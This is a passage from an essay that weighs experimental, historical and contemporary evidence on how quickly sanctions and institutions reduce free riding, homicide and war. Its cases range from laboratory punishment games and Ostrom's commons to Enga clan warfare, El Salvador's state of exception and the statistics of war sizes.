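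Punishment also lowered earnings before it raised them. In the first round, groups with fines earned roughly 40 per cent less than groups without them, because players fined one another so much. Groups with fixed partners were better off with fines by the fourth round, and reshuffled groups by the ninth. By the end, fines had raised earnings by about 20 per cent in the fixed groups and 10 per cent in the reshuffled ones.

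### Choosing a group that punishes

Fehr and Gächter imposed the rule on their players, so their experiment didn't show whether people would accept it voluntarily. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested this in an experiment published in 2006, which is also the first chapter of Gürerk's 2007 thesis, *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*. The 84 participants played 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player chose between a group whose members could fine or reward one another and a group whose members could do neither. Players shared only in their own group's project.

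Only 37 per cent of players chose the group with sanctions in the first round. They contributed more than players in the other group, 12.7 tokens on average against 7.3, but at first they earned less because they spent so much on fines. Free riders in the other group earned the most. More players copied them in the second round, and the contributions they relied on began to fall.

From the fifth round on, high contributors in the sanctioning group earned more than free riders outside it. By the tenth, members of the sanctioning group were contributing about 90 per cent of their tokens. In the last round, 93 per cent of all players chose that group and gave an average of 19.4 tokens out of 20, while the few outside it gave nothing.

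Of the players who moved into the sanctioning group, 27 per cent went from contributing nothing in one round to contributing everything in the next. About 17 per cent of those who moved the other way did the reverse. Most newcomers to the sanctioning group also began fining others at once, although they could have left that expense to existing members. The expense soon became trivial because nearly everyone contributed and there was hardly anyone to fine. In the later rounds, members who fined others earned under 2 per cent less than those who contributed but fined no one.

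Rewards achieved much less. In a later version of the experiment, participants chose between a group without sanctions and one whose members could only reward each other. Contributions in the reward group began fairly high and then fell. Gürerk suggests that cooperators mostly rewarded people who were already cooperating, whereas fines fell on those who were not. A reward also has to be paid every time, while a credible threat costs almost nothing to maintain.

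Another version of the experiment is relevant to the pessimist's claim that institutions are slow. The experimenters told new players how earlier groups had fared with and without punishment. These players were less reluctant to join the punishing group, reached full cooperation sooner and wasted less on fines. A society may likewise adopt an institution faster if it can see the results elsewhere, though laboratory rounds are a poor guide to how many years that would take.

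The original experiment had only seven sets of 12 players. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated it with 1,008 participants in seven European cities. The result met all their criteria in Bologna, Nuremberg, Utrecht, Valencia and Zurich. It was weaker in Warsaw and Oxford, where members of the sanctioning group did not earn significantly more in the last round, and only 64 per cent of Oxford players ended up in that group. In most cities, players were also less averse to sanctions at first than in the original experiment. The replication kept the original price of one token for a three-token fine, so it cannot show how expensive punishment could become before people stopped choosing it.

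### Diplomats and parking tickets

A natural experiment in New York involved how diplomats at the United Nations parked their cars. Diplomats have immunity from prosecution. The police could ticket their cars, but until late 2002 nobody could make them pay. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) reports that diplomats accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid tickets in about five years, with fines of over $18 million. The most common offence was stopping in a loading zone, typically across somebody else's driveway or business entrance.

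Fisman and Miguel used these tickets to study how officials behave when they can break a rule for private gain at no risk. They compared the number of unpaid tickets for diplomats from 149 countries with an index of corruption in each country, drawn mainly from surveys of experts and investors. Diplomats from Kuwait averaged 249 unpaid tickets each per year and those from Egypt 141, while those from Norway, Sweden and Canada averaged none. After allowing for the size of each mission, Fisman and Miguel found that having Norway's level of corruption rather than Nigeria's was associated with about 80 per cent fewer unpaid tickets.

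The pattern has many exceptions. Kuwait had the worst record but scored as less corrupt than the average country, while Colombia and Ecuador scored as fairly corrupt and had no unpaid tickets. Still, the link between corruption and unpaid tickets held when Fisman and Miguel accounted for national income, region and officials' pay. It also held for tickets issued late at night and well away from the United Nations, when the drivers were probably not on official business.

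In October 2002 the State Department gave New York City permission to remove the diplomatic plates from vehicles with three or more unpaid tickets. The city used this power against 30 countries as a warning to the rest, and unpaid tickets fell almost immediately by about 98 per cent. The average per Kuwaiti diplomat went from 249 a year to 0.15. The drop was nearly as steep when Fisman and Miguel included paid tickets, which suggests that most diplomats had begun parking legally rather than just paying their fines.

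The relative differences between countries persisted after the crackdown. Suppose diplomats from a corrupt country had averaged 50 tickets a year and those from a cleaner one 10. If both figures fall by 98 per cent, they become 1 and 0.2. The first group still gets five times as many tickets as the second, but the gap has shrunk from 40 tickets a year to less than one. This is roughly what happened. The relationship between corruption and tickets was about as strong after the crackdown as before it, which suggests that the diplomats kept the dispositions they had brought with them, even though their behaviour changed.

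Good behaviour depended on enforcement too. Diplomats collected more tickets the longer they stayed in New York, as if they were learning what they could get away with. Both the 2007 study and an earlier version, Fisman and Miguel (2006), *Cultures of Corruption*, found this increase, but it is unclear whose violations rose fastest. The 2007 study found the steepest proportional rise among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, while the earlier version found the steepest rise among those from the most corrupt ones.

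The earlier version also reports that diplomats' violations dropped by roughly 80 per cent after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for reasons unrelated to new penalties. The drop was sharper for countries with larger Muslim populations. Fisman and Miguel speculate that diplomats may have feared police harassment and bad publicity. Informal pressure can evidently change behaviour quickly too, but this effect was temporary, whereas the fall after the crackdown lasted until the data end in 2005.

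Parking rules are easy to enforce. An illegally parked car is in plain view with its number plate showing, and the city already had the police, the records and a national government willing to back it. Stopping 98 per cent of violations is a great success when the violation is a blocked driveway, but it would fall far short against the kind of weapon Bostrom imagines.

### Communities that police themselves

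The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that share a pasture, forest, fishery or irrigation system without an outside enforcer of that kind. Anyone in such a group who takes too much gains at the expense of the rest. Persson and Savulescu's herdsmen had only trust to rely on, but many real communities also have rules. The Swiss village of Törbel governs its mountain pastures, forests and irrigation channels in common. Its records of communal agreements go back to 1224 and its formal bylaws to 1483, according to Power Explained, an online reference site.

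Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, her Nobel lecture, argued that large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world contradict the presumption that governments always manage such resources better than their users do. She had looked for what the lasting arrangements had in common and arrived at eight design principles, which *Beyond Markets and States* sets out again:

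- clear boundaries around who may use the resource
- rules that suit local conditions
- a say for the users in changing those rules
- monitoring by insiders who answer to the users
- graduated sanctions, which start small and grow if the offender persists
- cheap, local ways of settling disputes
- recognition by the government of the users' right to organize
- for large systems, several layers of organization, with local groups inside wider ones

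Several of these make enforcement easy. When farmers take turns with the water in a channel, the one who is waiting has good reason to watch the one whose turn it is, so monitoring takes little effort and doesn't depend on public spirit. A small first fine also makes sense in a village, because the offender may have made a mistake or had a desperate week, and a harsh penalty could turn a neighbour into an enemy. He and everyone who hears of the fine still learn that people notice cheating, which reassures the conditional cooperators.

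Users also seem more likely to obey rules they helped make. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Ostrom's work states that people are more likely to violate rules imposed by outsiders or by powerful insiders, and that insiders are better at monitoring and enforcement. Ostrom also reports that players in laboratory versions of these problems took less from the shared resource and earned more once they could talk to each other, even though nothing bound them to keep their word.

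This work has held up fairly well. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, analysed 91 studies that bore on the principles and found them well supported. The principles are better evidence against the first premise of the pessimist's argument than against the second. Ordinary, self-interested people have maintained such arrangements for centuries, but the rules generally evolved over long periods, and principles drawn from lasting institutions do not show how to create new ones quickly.

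Graduated sanctions also work only if the community can survive the first offence. The same is true of the laboratory fines, after which free riders usually contributed more in the next round, and of the New York rule, which allowed each car a few unpaid tickets. They all depend on people learning from penalties over repeated encounters. That suits overgrazing, tax evasion or the gradual build-up of an arsenal, but it does not protect against an act that does irreparable damage the first time.

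### When people punish the cooperators

Most of the early experiments on punishment took place in the United States and western Europe. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, using the prices from the example above. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with fines and ten without.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without fines | With fines |
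|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Without fines, students in Melbourne cooperated the least of any city, and those in Athens only a little more. With fines, contributions nearly tripled in Melbourne but fell slightly in Athens. Fines raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

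This was because some players fined people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It occurred in every city, but it was rare in some, while in others players punished generous members as harshly as free riders. People contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (a correlation of −0.90). This makes sense, since a free rider gains little by reforming if he expects to be fined either way.

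Much of the punishment of cooperators was probably revenge. Players never learned who had fined them, but a free rider could guess that a high contributor had done it. In most cities, players who had just been fined were more inclined to punish cooperators in the next round. The urge to retaliate can therefore destroy cooperation as well as protect it. Some players may also have wanted to finish ahead of the others, or disliked people whose generosity made them look bad.

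Antisocial punishment was more severe in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were readier to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. This is evidence for the pessimists' second premise. If a simple rule works only where people already trust the courts and disapprove of cheats, a country where those attitudes are rare may need to develop them first, which could take generations. But the evidence is a correlation among groups of students in 16 cities, so it cannot show whether weak law causes antisocial punishment or something else causes both.

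The experiment by Herrmann and colleagues also tested one kind of rule, under which anyone could punish anyone else anonymously and without giving a reason. Courts and police forces exist partly to prevent that. Herrmann and colleagues see the damage done by revenge as another reason for modern societies to leave punishment to the state. The Athenian students' response to anonymous fines from strangers is therefore weak evidence about how Athenians respond to a judge. The diplomats are better evidence about official enforcement, and those from corrupt countries cut their violations as sharply as everyone else.

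### Agreeing to be bound

Group members can punish cheaters themselves or have an enforcer do it. Paying an enforcer brings back the second-order free-rider problem in another form, because everyone would like the others to pay. *Sanctions as honest signals* (Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues, 2014) presents a mathematical model of pool punishment, in which a group pays for a central institution before anyone has cheated. The advance payment can signal that the group is prepared to punish. Without that signal, the institution survives in the model only if it also punishes people who refuse to pay for it, as governments do when they prosecute tax evaders.

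Selfish people can have a reason to agree to such an institution. In the game, a selfish player does best when the others contribute and he does not, which gives him 44 tokens, but the other three will not agree to that. If the choice is between a rule that binds all four players and no rule at all, he gets 32 tokens with the rule and 20 without it, so he should vote for the rule. He can do so while still intending to cheat if enforcement ever lapses.

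In these cases, cooperative reform and coercion are parts of the same arrangement, though the pessimist's argument treats them as alternatives. Gürerk's players chose to join a group that could fine them, and the fines then made it safe to contribute. Ostrom's villagers agree on who may watch and penalize them. The diplomats in New York are the exception, since nobody asked for their consent, but the city and national governments that coerced them answer to voters. Coercion of this sort is mild, and the people subject to it helped set its limits, so its success does not justify the much harsher measures that pessimists have in mind.

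People accept such rules most readily when they would lose a lot by refusing. The free riders in Gürerk's experiment got no share of the sanctioning group's project while they stayed out of it, and contributions in their own group collapsed, so they had a strong reason to move. A village can likewise shut a farmer who refuses its rules out of the pasture or the irrigation channel. When outsiders get the benefits anyway, a selfish person does best by staying out while the rules bind everyone else, and he will join only if somebody can make him. A government that stays out of a climate treaty is in this position, because it shares in whatever the members achieve and no authority above states can compel it to join.

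## How fast institutions have reduced violence

The laboratory fines changed behaviour within minutes, and the New York parking crackdown did so almost at once. Killing is harder to stop than free riding or illegal parking, because people often kill in anger or to defend their honour. Even so, it fell a great deal in Europe over about five centuries, among the Enga people of Papua New Guinea over about fifteen years, and in El Salvador over ten years. We can roughly compare these cases by how long killing took to fall by half.

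### Five centuries of European homicide

In 1278 royal judges in London recorded 145 killings from the previous twenty-five years, typically the result of a quarrel that turned into a fight. The city had perhaps 40,000 inhabitants, so its homicide rate was around 15 per 100,000 people a year. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner 2003) combined nearly 400 local estimates of this kind from across western Europe with the national statistics that most countries began to keep in the nineteenth century.

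| Period | Average homicides per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| 13th and 14th centuries | 32 |
| 15th century | 41 |
| 16th century | 19 |
| 17th century | 11 |
| 18th century | 3.2 |
| 19th century | 2.6 |
| 20th century | 1.4 |

Simplified to a fall from 30 to 1 over 500 years, the decline amounts to about five halvings, or one a century, which is about 0.7 per cent a year.

The medieval figures are rough, but errors in them are unlikely to account for a fall this large. Many early estimates come from court records, and in Amsterdam perhaps as few as one killing in ten brought a suspect to court, so the true medieval rate may have been even higher. But better medicine makes the fall in violence look bigger than it was. In seventeenth-century Castile, about 30 per cent of homicide victims lived for more than a day after the attack, and modern doctors could probably save most people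 with such wounds. Most historians agree, however, that medicine made little difference before the late nineteenth century, and by then most of the fall had happened.

The decline seems to have started in England and the Low Countries, but some other regions changed much faster than the average. Scandinavia's rate fell from about 24 in the first half of the seventeenth century to 0.7 in the second half of the eighteenth, halving about every 30 years. Italy's rate was still 12 in 1850–74, then fell at about the same speed to 1.3 a century later. The Scandinavian speed is approximate because the early figures come from local court records and the later ones from national death statistics.

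The best-known explanation comes from the sociologist Norbert Elias. He argued in the 1930s that kings gradually stripped warrior nobles of their military role and gave the state a monopoly on violence, while trade made people depend on more and more other people. Both changes rewarded those who kept their temper and planned ahead. Self-restraint became a habit, first at court and then among the rest of the population.

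Some of the evidence fits the view that institutions reduced violence. Medieval nobles were at least as violent as other people, and in northern Europe they seem to have given up violence before the poor did. Courts also became stricter. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher who stabbed another butcher to death for insulting his family paid a fine to the victim's relatives and went on to live a respectable life. By the seventeenth century, judges in much of Europe treated such a killing as a serious crime that the two families could no longer settle between themselves.

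But a strong state cannot be the whole explanation. Homicide fell early in the Low Countries, which had no powerful central government, and in England, which had few soldiers and a small bureaucracy. Italian cities stayed violent despite large police forces, one of which had an officer for every 145 inhabitants. Killings in Swedish towns declined after about 1630 without matching growth in state intervention, while the Lutheran church was preaching about sin and human dignity. Other historians emphasize the decline of the belief that a man had to defend his honour with a knife, or the rise of individualism, which released people from the duty to avenge their relatives. Eisner thinks the fall corresponds "more with integration based on trust than with control based on coercion."

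These explanations are hard to choose between because states, trade, literacy and churches were all changing at the same time. In the early 1880s, for example, the homicide rate was 45.1 in the district of Palermo and 3.6 in the district of Milan. That gap fits the commercial explanation, but literacy was also higher in northern Italy. Historians also devised most of the explanations after seeing the figures.

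The number of serious violent offenders fell greatly over these centuries, but their typical age and sex hardly changed. The decline was mainly in fights between men in public places. This is consistent with dispositions staying much the same while customs and rules changed, though Elias believed that people's personalities had changed too.

Most of the decline in violence has lasted. Homicide reached its lowest known level in most of Europe around 1950, and then violent crime rose throughout the Western world. Eisner's *Modernity Strikes Back?* attributes both the long decline and the later increase mainly to changes in how often men attacked one another in public. England's homicide rate rose sharply, from 0.7 per 100,000 people in 1950–74 to 1.2 in 1975–94, but was still far below the medieval rate of about 23.

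European homicide rates halved once a century, which strongly supports the pessimist's second premise, that institutions work slowly. However, the fall to a thirtieth of the former level was largely a side effect of other changes. Nobody set out to achieve it, and for most of the period nobody could have measured it. It is therefore a poor guide to how fast a society can reduce violence when it tries.

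### Guns and courts among the Enga

The Enga, a people of about half a million in the highlands of Papua New Guinea, grow sweet potatoes and raise pigs, which they have long used as a kind of money. Their clans, of roughly 300 to 1,000 members each, have fought one another for centuries, usually to avenge an injury or restore a balance of power. Since about 1850 they have also made peace by paying their enemies compensation in pigs and other valuables. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner and the Enga lawyer Nitze Pupu studied these wars and found that the average war before colonial rule killed 3.7 people, according to the University of Utah's *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (2012).

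Armed Australian officials kept the peace from the 1950s, but *The End of War in Papua New Guinea* (2014) describes tribal warfare suddenly returning to the highlands in the mid-to-late 1970s, around independence. The fighters still used bows and arrows. A 1984 official review of law and order in the country called it "remarkable that guns are never used" (Dinnen and Forsyth, *Stop the see-saw*, 2024).

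In 1990 some young Enga men started an arms race by using shotguns and semi-automatic rifles, which dismayed most of their people. Youths took control of the fighting from the elders and hired gunmen known as Rambos. Ambushes and raids replaced pitched battles. When one elder tried to settle a conflict in the old way, young men with rifles told him his time was over. About 500 wars killed 4,816 people between 1991 and 2010. Clan warfare alone killed around 50 of every 100,000 people a year, more than Europe's average homicide rate in the fifteenth century.

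| Period | Average deaths per war |
|---|---|
| Before colonial rule | 3.7 |
| 1991–95 | 19 |
| 1996–2000 | 17 |
| 2001–05 | 10 |
| 2006–10 | 5 |

Wars became less deadly before they became less common. Their number kept rising until about 2009, but elders and courts were stopping them sooner. The share of wars that killed no more than five people rose from 23 per cent in 1991–95 to 74 per cent in 2006–10. By 2010–11 the clans were fighting few wars.

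The courts responsible for the decline existed before the guns arrived. A 1974 law set up village courts, in which local leaders serve as magistrates and apply custom. In 1982 the courts gained a branch for conflicts between clans, called Operation Mekim Save. Its senior magistrates hold open-air hearings, over several sessions if necessary, and listen to both clans until they agree on compensation. The payment has no upper limit, and a clan often gives more than it agreed to, for the sake of peace and its own honour. The journalist Bruce Bower reported in *Science News* that by the time the wars began to subside, magistrates had mobile phones and vehicles and could reach trouble quickly.

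Wiessner (2020), in *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts*, analysed 333 cases from ordinary village courts, which deal with theft, assault, land and marriage. Each hearing lasts one to three hours and draws between 30 and 200 or more people. Both sides tell their stories, others give their opinions, and the magistrates set a payment to the victim. Relatives and neighbours often help the offender pay, but they become less willing if he keeps offending. Bystanders seldom try to punish anyone.

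Compensation avoids one problem with the laboratory fines, which gave injured players nothing and often provoked revenge. An Enga clan that accepts pigs and a public admission of fault has less reason to retaliate, and the offender can go back to normal life. The formal state courts were much less useful. Only 10 per cent of their cases ended in a fine or prison sentence, because witnesses failed to appear or the parties took the dispute elsewhere. In the courts for conflicts between clans, 98 per cent of cases ended in a compensation order, a settlement or an agreement to negotiate.

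It is unclear how much the courts contributed to the improvement, since they had existed throughout the worst of the killing. Wiessner also credits Christianity and, above all, exhaustion. Fighting had emptied whole valleys and burned schools, and people could see that it gained them nothing. The courts may have worked because they gave people who already wanted peace a way to make it. *Toward peace* (Wiessner and Pupu, 2012) describes the same sequence, with people calling on the elders to adapt the old institutions only in response to the devastation.

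The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has argued that societies became less violent over time, told Bower that such methods could not keep order in a complex society without a state. He added that even the most peaceful Enga had homicide rates several times higher than those of modern Western nations. Wiessner partly agrees. She writes that this kind of justice is hard to extend to larger societies and does not remove dangerous people.

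### The fighting returns

Wiessner and Pupu warned in 2012 that discontented young men and disputes over natural resources could set off another round of wars. Ten years later, widespread fighting had returned. Fotheringham (2024), in *PNG politicians, pastors supply weapons to fuel deadly tribal wars*, reports consistent violence in Enga since the 2022 national elections. Sandis Tsaka, the province's chief administrator, made the accusation in the title just after his brother died in a raid.

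*Enga tribal violence* (Kabuni, 2024) reports 60 deaths in 2023 and another 49 in February 2024. The PA-X Peace Agreements Database gives estimates of 25 to 50 deaths for 18 February, the worst day that month. In September 2024, fighting among 17 tribes around the Porgera gold mine killed up to 30 more people, and the government declared a state of emergency and authorized lethal force.

Several attempts to make peace have failed. In March 2024 tribal leaders met government negotiators in the capital and agreed to a three-month ceasefire that did not require them to surrender their weapons (account in the PA-X Peace Agreements Database, 2024). That October a killing broke a peace accord between two tribes in the Wapenamanda district, according to a police officer quoted in NBC PNG's *Wapenamanda tribal peace accord broken* (2024). Another conflict began there in August 2025 and had killed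 more than 30 people by the time court-ordered mediation produced a ceasefire (NBC PNG, *Ceasefire brings hope as Wapenamanda tribes move towards peace*). The two tribes signed a peace agreement in November, but within about a week PNG Haus Bung's *Wapenamada Conflict Continues Despite Peace Agreement* (2025) described the fighting as still intense. In August 2026 the provincial governor was urging people to hand in illegal guns (Dumavi, *Ipatas Backs Gun Amnesty in Enga Province*, 2026).

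Whether Enga is as violent as it was in the 1990s depends on which figure for 2023 is right. Clan wars killed about 240 people a year between 1991 and 2010. Kabuni's figure for 2023 is a quarter of that. The PA-X database cites a count of 220 casualties that year from a project that tracks armed conflicts worldwide, but that count may include the wounded.

The courts had reduced the killing without removing the guns. Kabuni puts the number of illegal firearms in Papua New Guinea at about 50,000 and notes that local warlords often overpower the police. Mining has added to the causes of conflict. O'Regan (2026), in *Does extreme rainfall trigger tribal violence in PNG?*, found that violence in Enga was concentrated near the Porgera mine, where people have long quarrelled over land and royalties. Dinnen and Forsyth add that the old way of making peace required the two sides' losses to be roughly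 equal, which is harder to achieve when rifles kill so many people. They also criticize governments for sending in soldiers only briefly, and want a permanent state presence that works with local leaders and includes reliable courts.

This is probably the closest real example of the race between technology and institutions that pessimists worry about. A new weapon spread quickly. Institutions designed for fighting with bows and arrows took about fifteen years to adapt, and the improvement was temporary.

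### El Salvador's mass detention

El Salvador cut its homicide rate much faster and with far more force. The country had 6,656 homicides in 2015 (106.3 per 100,000 people) and 82 in 2025 (1.3 per 100,000), according to BBC figures cited in *From World's Most Dangerous Nation to Safest in the Americas* (Delgado, 2026). For decades, gangs had controlled large areas through murder, extortion and the forced recruitment of children.

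In March 2022, after gangs killed 87 people in three days, President Nayib Bukele's government in El Salvador declared a state of exception that lets police arrest people without a warrant. It was supposed to last thirty days. Prensa Libre's *Vigente desde 2022* (2026) reports that Congress, where Bukele's party has a majority, extended it for the 55th time in September 2026. By October the authorities had detained about 93,000 people, almost 90 per cent of whom had not been tried, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Casi 82 mil detenidos en la “guerra” antipandillas de El Salvador* (2026). Those detained amount to about 1.5 per cent of the population.

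More than four-fifths of the decline in El Salvador's homicide rate came before the mass arrests. The official rate had fallen every year since 2015 and was about 18 per 100,000 in 2021. The reasons are disputed. WOLA's *Mass incarceration and democratic deterioration* notes that earlier governments had negotiated truces between the gangs. A truce in 2012 reduced killings sharply, but it collapsed, and homicide climbed to its peak in 2015. In 2021 the United States Treasury accused Bukele's officials of also making a secret deal with the gangs, which he denied. If the accusation is true, gang leaders had chosen to kill less and could change their minds, as they may have done in March 2022.

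The detentions still seem to have made a large difference. If the homicide rate had kept falling at its average pace from 2015 to 2021, it would have reached between 5 and 6 per 100,000 people by 2025, or about 350 killings instead of 82. Critics continue to dispute the official homicide figures, as Prensa Libre's *¿El país más seguro del mundo?* (2026) describes. But the Inter-American Dialogue's *El Salvador* (2025) found that security had improved substantially according to official statistics, surveys and experts. BBC News Mundo's *Cómo ha cambiado la vida en El Salvador en los 4 años* (2026) describes visits to communities that were relieved to be free of the gangs, though its headline includes a quotation that translates as "the fear is a different one now."

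Nobody knows how many of the detainees are innocent, but the number is clearly large. According to Amnesty International's *El Salvador* (2026), officials say they have released about 8,000 people after finding them innocent. El Salvador Now's *More than 33000 people detained by Bukele* (2026) reports that over 33,000 detainees were not listed as gang members in police records. It calculates that the authorities arrested at least one person without gang ties for every two gang members. This assumes that the records listed every gang member, which is doubtful, so some of the 33,000 may have belonged to gangs. Cristosal, a human rights group, has collected 3,655 complaints of arbitrary arrest, but they come from families who chose to complain, so they can't be used to estimate how common such arrests are.

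The methods of arrest make mistakes likely. Amnesty International found that the authorities often arrested people because of where they lived, how they looked or what an anonymous accuser had said about them. Judges frequently dismissed evidence of a job, studies or family ties without looking at it properly. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) adds that an amendment in August 2025 allowed the state to hold people accused of belonging to criminal organizations for up to five years before trial.

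Buitrago (2026), in *Régimen de excepción de Bukele*, reports that the legal aid group Socorro Jurídico Humanitario has counted 554 detainees who died in prison and believes that 94 per cent of them had no gang ties. That is about 125 deaths a year, compared with 82 homicides in the whole country in 2025. Some of these prisoners would have died of illness anyway. But about 1,000 fewer people were murdered in 2025 than would have been at the 2021 rate, though many of those murders might have been avoided without mass arrests if the earlier trend had continued.

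It is too early to know whether the gain will last, because the government has never lifted the state of exception. In May 2025 the security minister told the BBC that at least 4,500 members of one gang, MS-13, were still free. The state will also have to try about 82,000 detainees, release them or keep holding them without a verdict.

### Speed and force

The table compares how fast killing fell in each case. The Enga figures are deaths per war and the others are annual homicides per 100,000 people, so only large differences in speed are informative.

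| Case | Start | End | Average time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 41 (15th century) | 1.4 (20th century) | About 100 years |
| Scandinavia | 24 (1600–1650) | 0.7 (1750–1800) | About 30 years |
| Italy | 12 (1850–74) | 1.3 (1950–74) | About 30 years |
| Enga | 19 (1991–95) | 5 (2006–10) | About 8 years |
| El Salvador before the mass detentions | 106 (2015) | 18 (2021) | A little over 2 years |
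| El Salvador since then | 18 (2021) | 1.3 (2025) | About 1 year |

The fastest fall in violence, in El Salvador, also involved the most force, which supports the pessimist's case. But the country's homicide rate was already falling very quickly before the mass arrests, and the Enga made rapid progress with courts that relied mainly on persuasion and compensation paid in pigs. Force also has a poor record in Enga. Colonial officials kept the peace there for about twenty years, but then the wars resumed. Later governments sent in soldiers, whose effect seldom lasted after they left.

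A more convincing explanation is that El Salvador and the Enga reduced violence faster because they used institutions they already had. El Salvador had an army, a police force and a congress that could pass emergency measures at once, and the Enga had courts and a custom of paying compensation that was more than a century old. Early modern Europeans were still building their states, courts and schools. If this is right, a society can adapt an institution in a few years but may need generations to create one. The speed at which violence fell within countries would then be weak evidence of how fast it could fall between them, because there is no international police force or court with similar powers to adapt.

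Of the three cases, the slowest improvement has also been the most durable. European homicide rose in the late twentieth century but stayed far below its medieval level, while the Enga lost at least part of their gain in little more than a decade. Three cases are too few to prove that slow change lasts longer, but habits and expectations developed over generations are plausibly harder to undo than a ceasefire or an emergency law.

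### When the first disaster is final

In El Salvador and Enga, the decisive measures came only after many people had died. The Enga turned back to their courts after about fifteen years of gun warfare, and El Salvador began its mass arrests after decades of gang violence and one especially bloody weekend. People often need to see a disaster before they will accept the sacrifices needed to prevent one. Societies can learn this way if enough people survive to change the rules.

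Learning from disaster can't work if the first disaster destroys the society that would have learned from it. Suppose a technology has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe that nobody survives. The chance of getting through a century is about 37 per cent. If people begin the century by adopting a reform that halves the yearly risk, the chance rises to about 61 per cent. But if they will adopt the reform only after a catastrophe, the chance stays at 37 per cent, even if the reform would have removed the danger completely. They also have little evidence to persuade them that they need the reform, because no such catastrophe has happened yet.

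Smaller accidents, near misses and other people's disasters can provide some of that evidence. Players in Gürerk's experiments adopted sanctions sooner when they knew how earlier groups had done. But people can easily dismiss a near miss as proof that the existing precautions work, and in a global catastrophe there is no other group to learn from.

The Enga also show that people can sometimes act before a disaster. Until 1990 they rejected guns in warfare because they foresaw the carnage. But this restraint was informal, and when a few young men broke it, no court or police force was strong enough to uphold it. Clans that would have preferred bows and arrows then had to get guns too.

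## Whether war between states has become rarer

Wars between states are a harder test of whether people can reduce violence than homicide is, because no police force has authority over governments. They also matter more to the pessimist's argument, because governments own the most destructive weapons. Researchers disagree about whether these wars have become rarer since 1945, partly because the largest wars are so infrequent that a change in their frequency takes a long time to detect.

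### Pinker's case for a decline

Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) makes the best-known case that war has declined. The book covers many kinds of violence over many centuries, but its argument about war focuses on the period since 1945. The United States and the Soviet Union went through many crises without fighting an all-out war, a period the historian John Gaddis had called the Long Peace. Pinker called the years after the Cold War the New Peace. Reiter noted in *Only the Dead and the Future of War* (2020) that Pinker relied mostly on line graphs of standard data.

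Pinker adjusted war deaths for the world's population at the time. A war that kills a million people kills one person in 1,000 in a world of one billion, but one in 8,000 in a world of eight billion. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) objects that this adjustment nearly always produces an apparent decline, because population has grown so much. The adjustment also assumes that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel defend the adjustment by comparing it to a homicide rate. In 2018 India had more than 12 times as many homicides as El Salvador, but the average Indian was far safer. Both measures are useful, but the unadjusted one is more relevant to how often governments start large wars.

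According to a review by the economist Michael Spagat, Pinker thinks human nature has a dark side and is largely fixed, but trade and strong states have changed people's environment. Pinker also credits the spread of reason and empathy for the decline in war, and he expects that decline to be uneven and reversible. He can therefore accept much of the pessimist's first premise, that dispositions persist, and still argue that wars have become less common.

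### Why decades of peace are weak evidence

Most wars are small, and a few very large ones account for most of the deaths. The median war between states since 1823 has killed 7,900 people in battle (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025, *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*). The Second World War killed over 16 million in battle, about 2,100 times as many. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

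Human height is different, since nobody is even twice as tall as the average. Clauset imagines that the heights of Americans had a heavy tail but the same average as now. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking along a line of these people could pass only tiny ones for a long time and wrongly conclude that there were no giants.

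In the mid-twentieth century, the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson found that the sizes of wars follow a power law. He also proposed that wars begin at random, with a constant average rate. Clauset found that both ideas still fit the record. His estimates imply that, for any number of battle deaths above about 7,000, wars at least that deadly are only about 3.4 times as common as wars at least ten times as deadly.

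Suppose the chance of a great war is 1 per cent a year, or about one war a century. The chance of going 80 years without one is then about 45 per cent, or about 67 per cent if reforms halved the annual risk at the start. Eighty years without a great war are therefore only about one and a half times as likely if the reforms worked. Someone who initially gave the reforms an even chance of having worked should now be about 60 per cent confident that they did. If the risk had stayed at 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding a great war would fall below 5 per cent, the usual threshold for statistical significance, only after nearly 300 years.

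Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, estimated the waiting times between conflicts using data on 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years.

| Deaths in the conflict | Average wait between such conflicts | Average wait if deaths are scaled to today's population |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 34 years | 13 years |
| At least 5 million | 93 years | 35 years |
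| At least 10 million | 133 years | 52 years |
| At least 50 million | 346 years | 104 years |

The intervals between very deadly conflicts also vary enormously, so Cirillo and Taleb argued that sixty years without a conflict that killed 5 million people could not show that the risk had fallen. They say their results contradict the Long Peace, but they also concede that the data are not evidence for or against a structural change, which is easier to defend. Their list includes civil wars and mass killings by dictators, so it is only indirect evidence about wars between states. Many of the early death tolls are little better than guesses, though the heavy tail remained when Cirillo and Taleb varied the figures or removed some of the conflicts.

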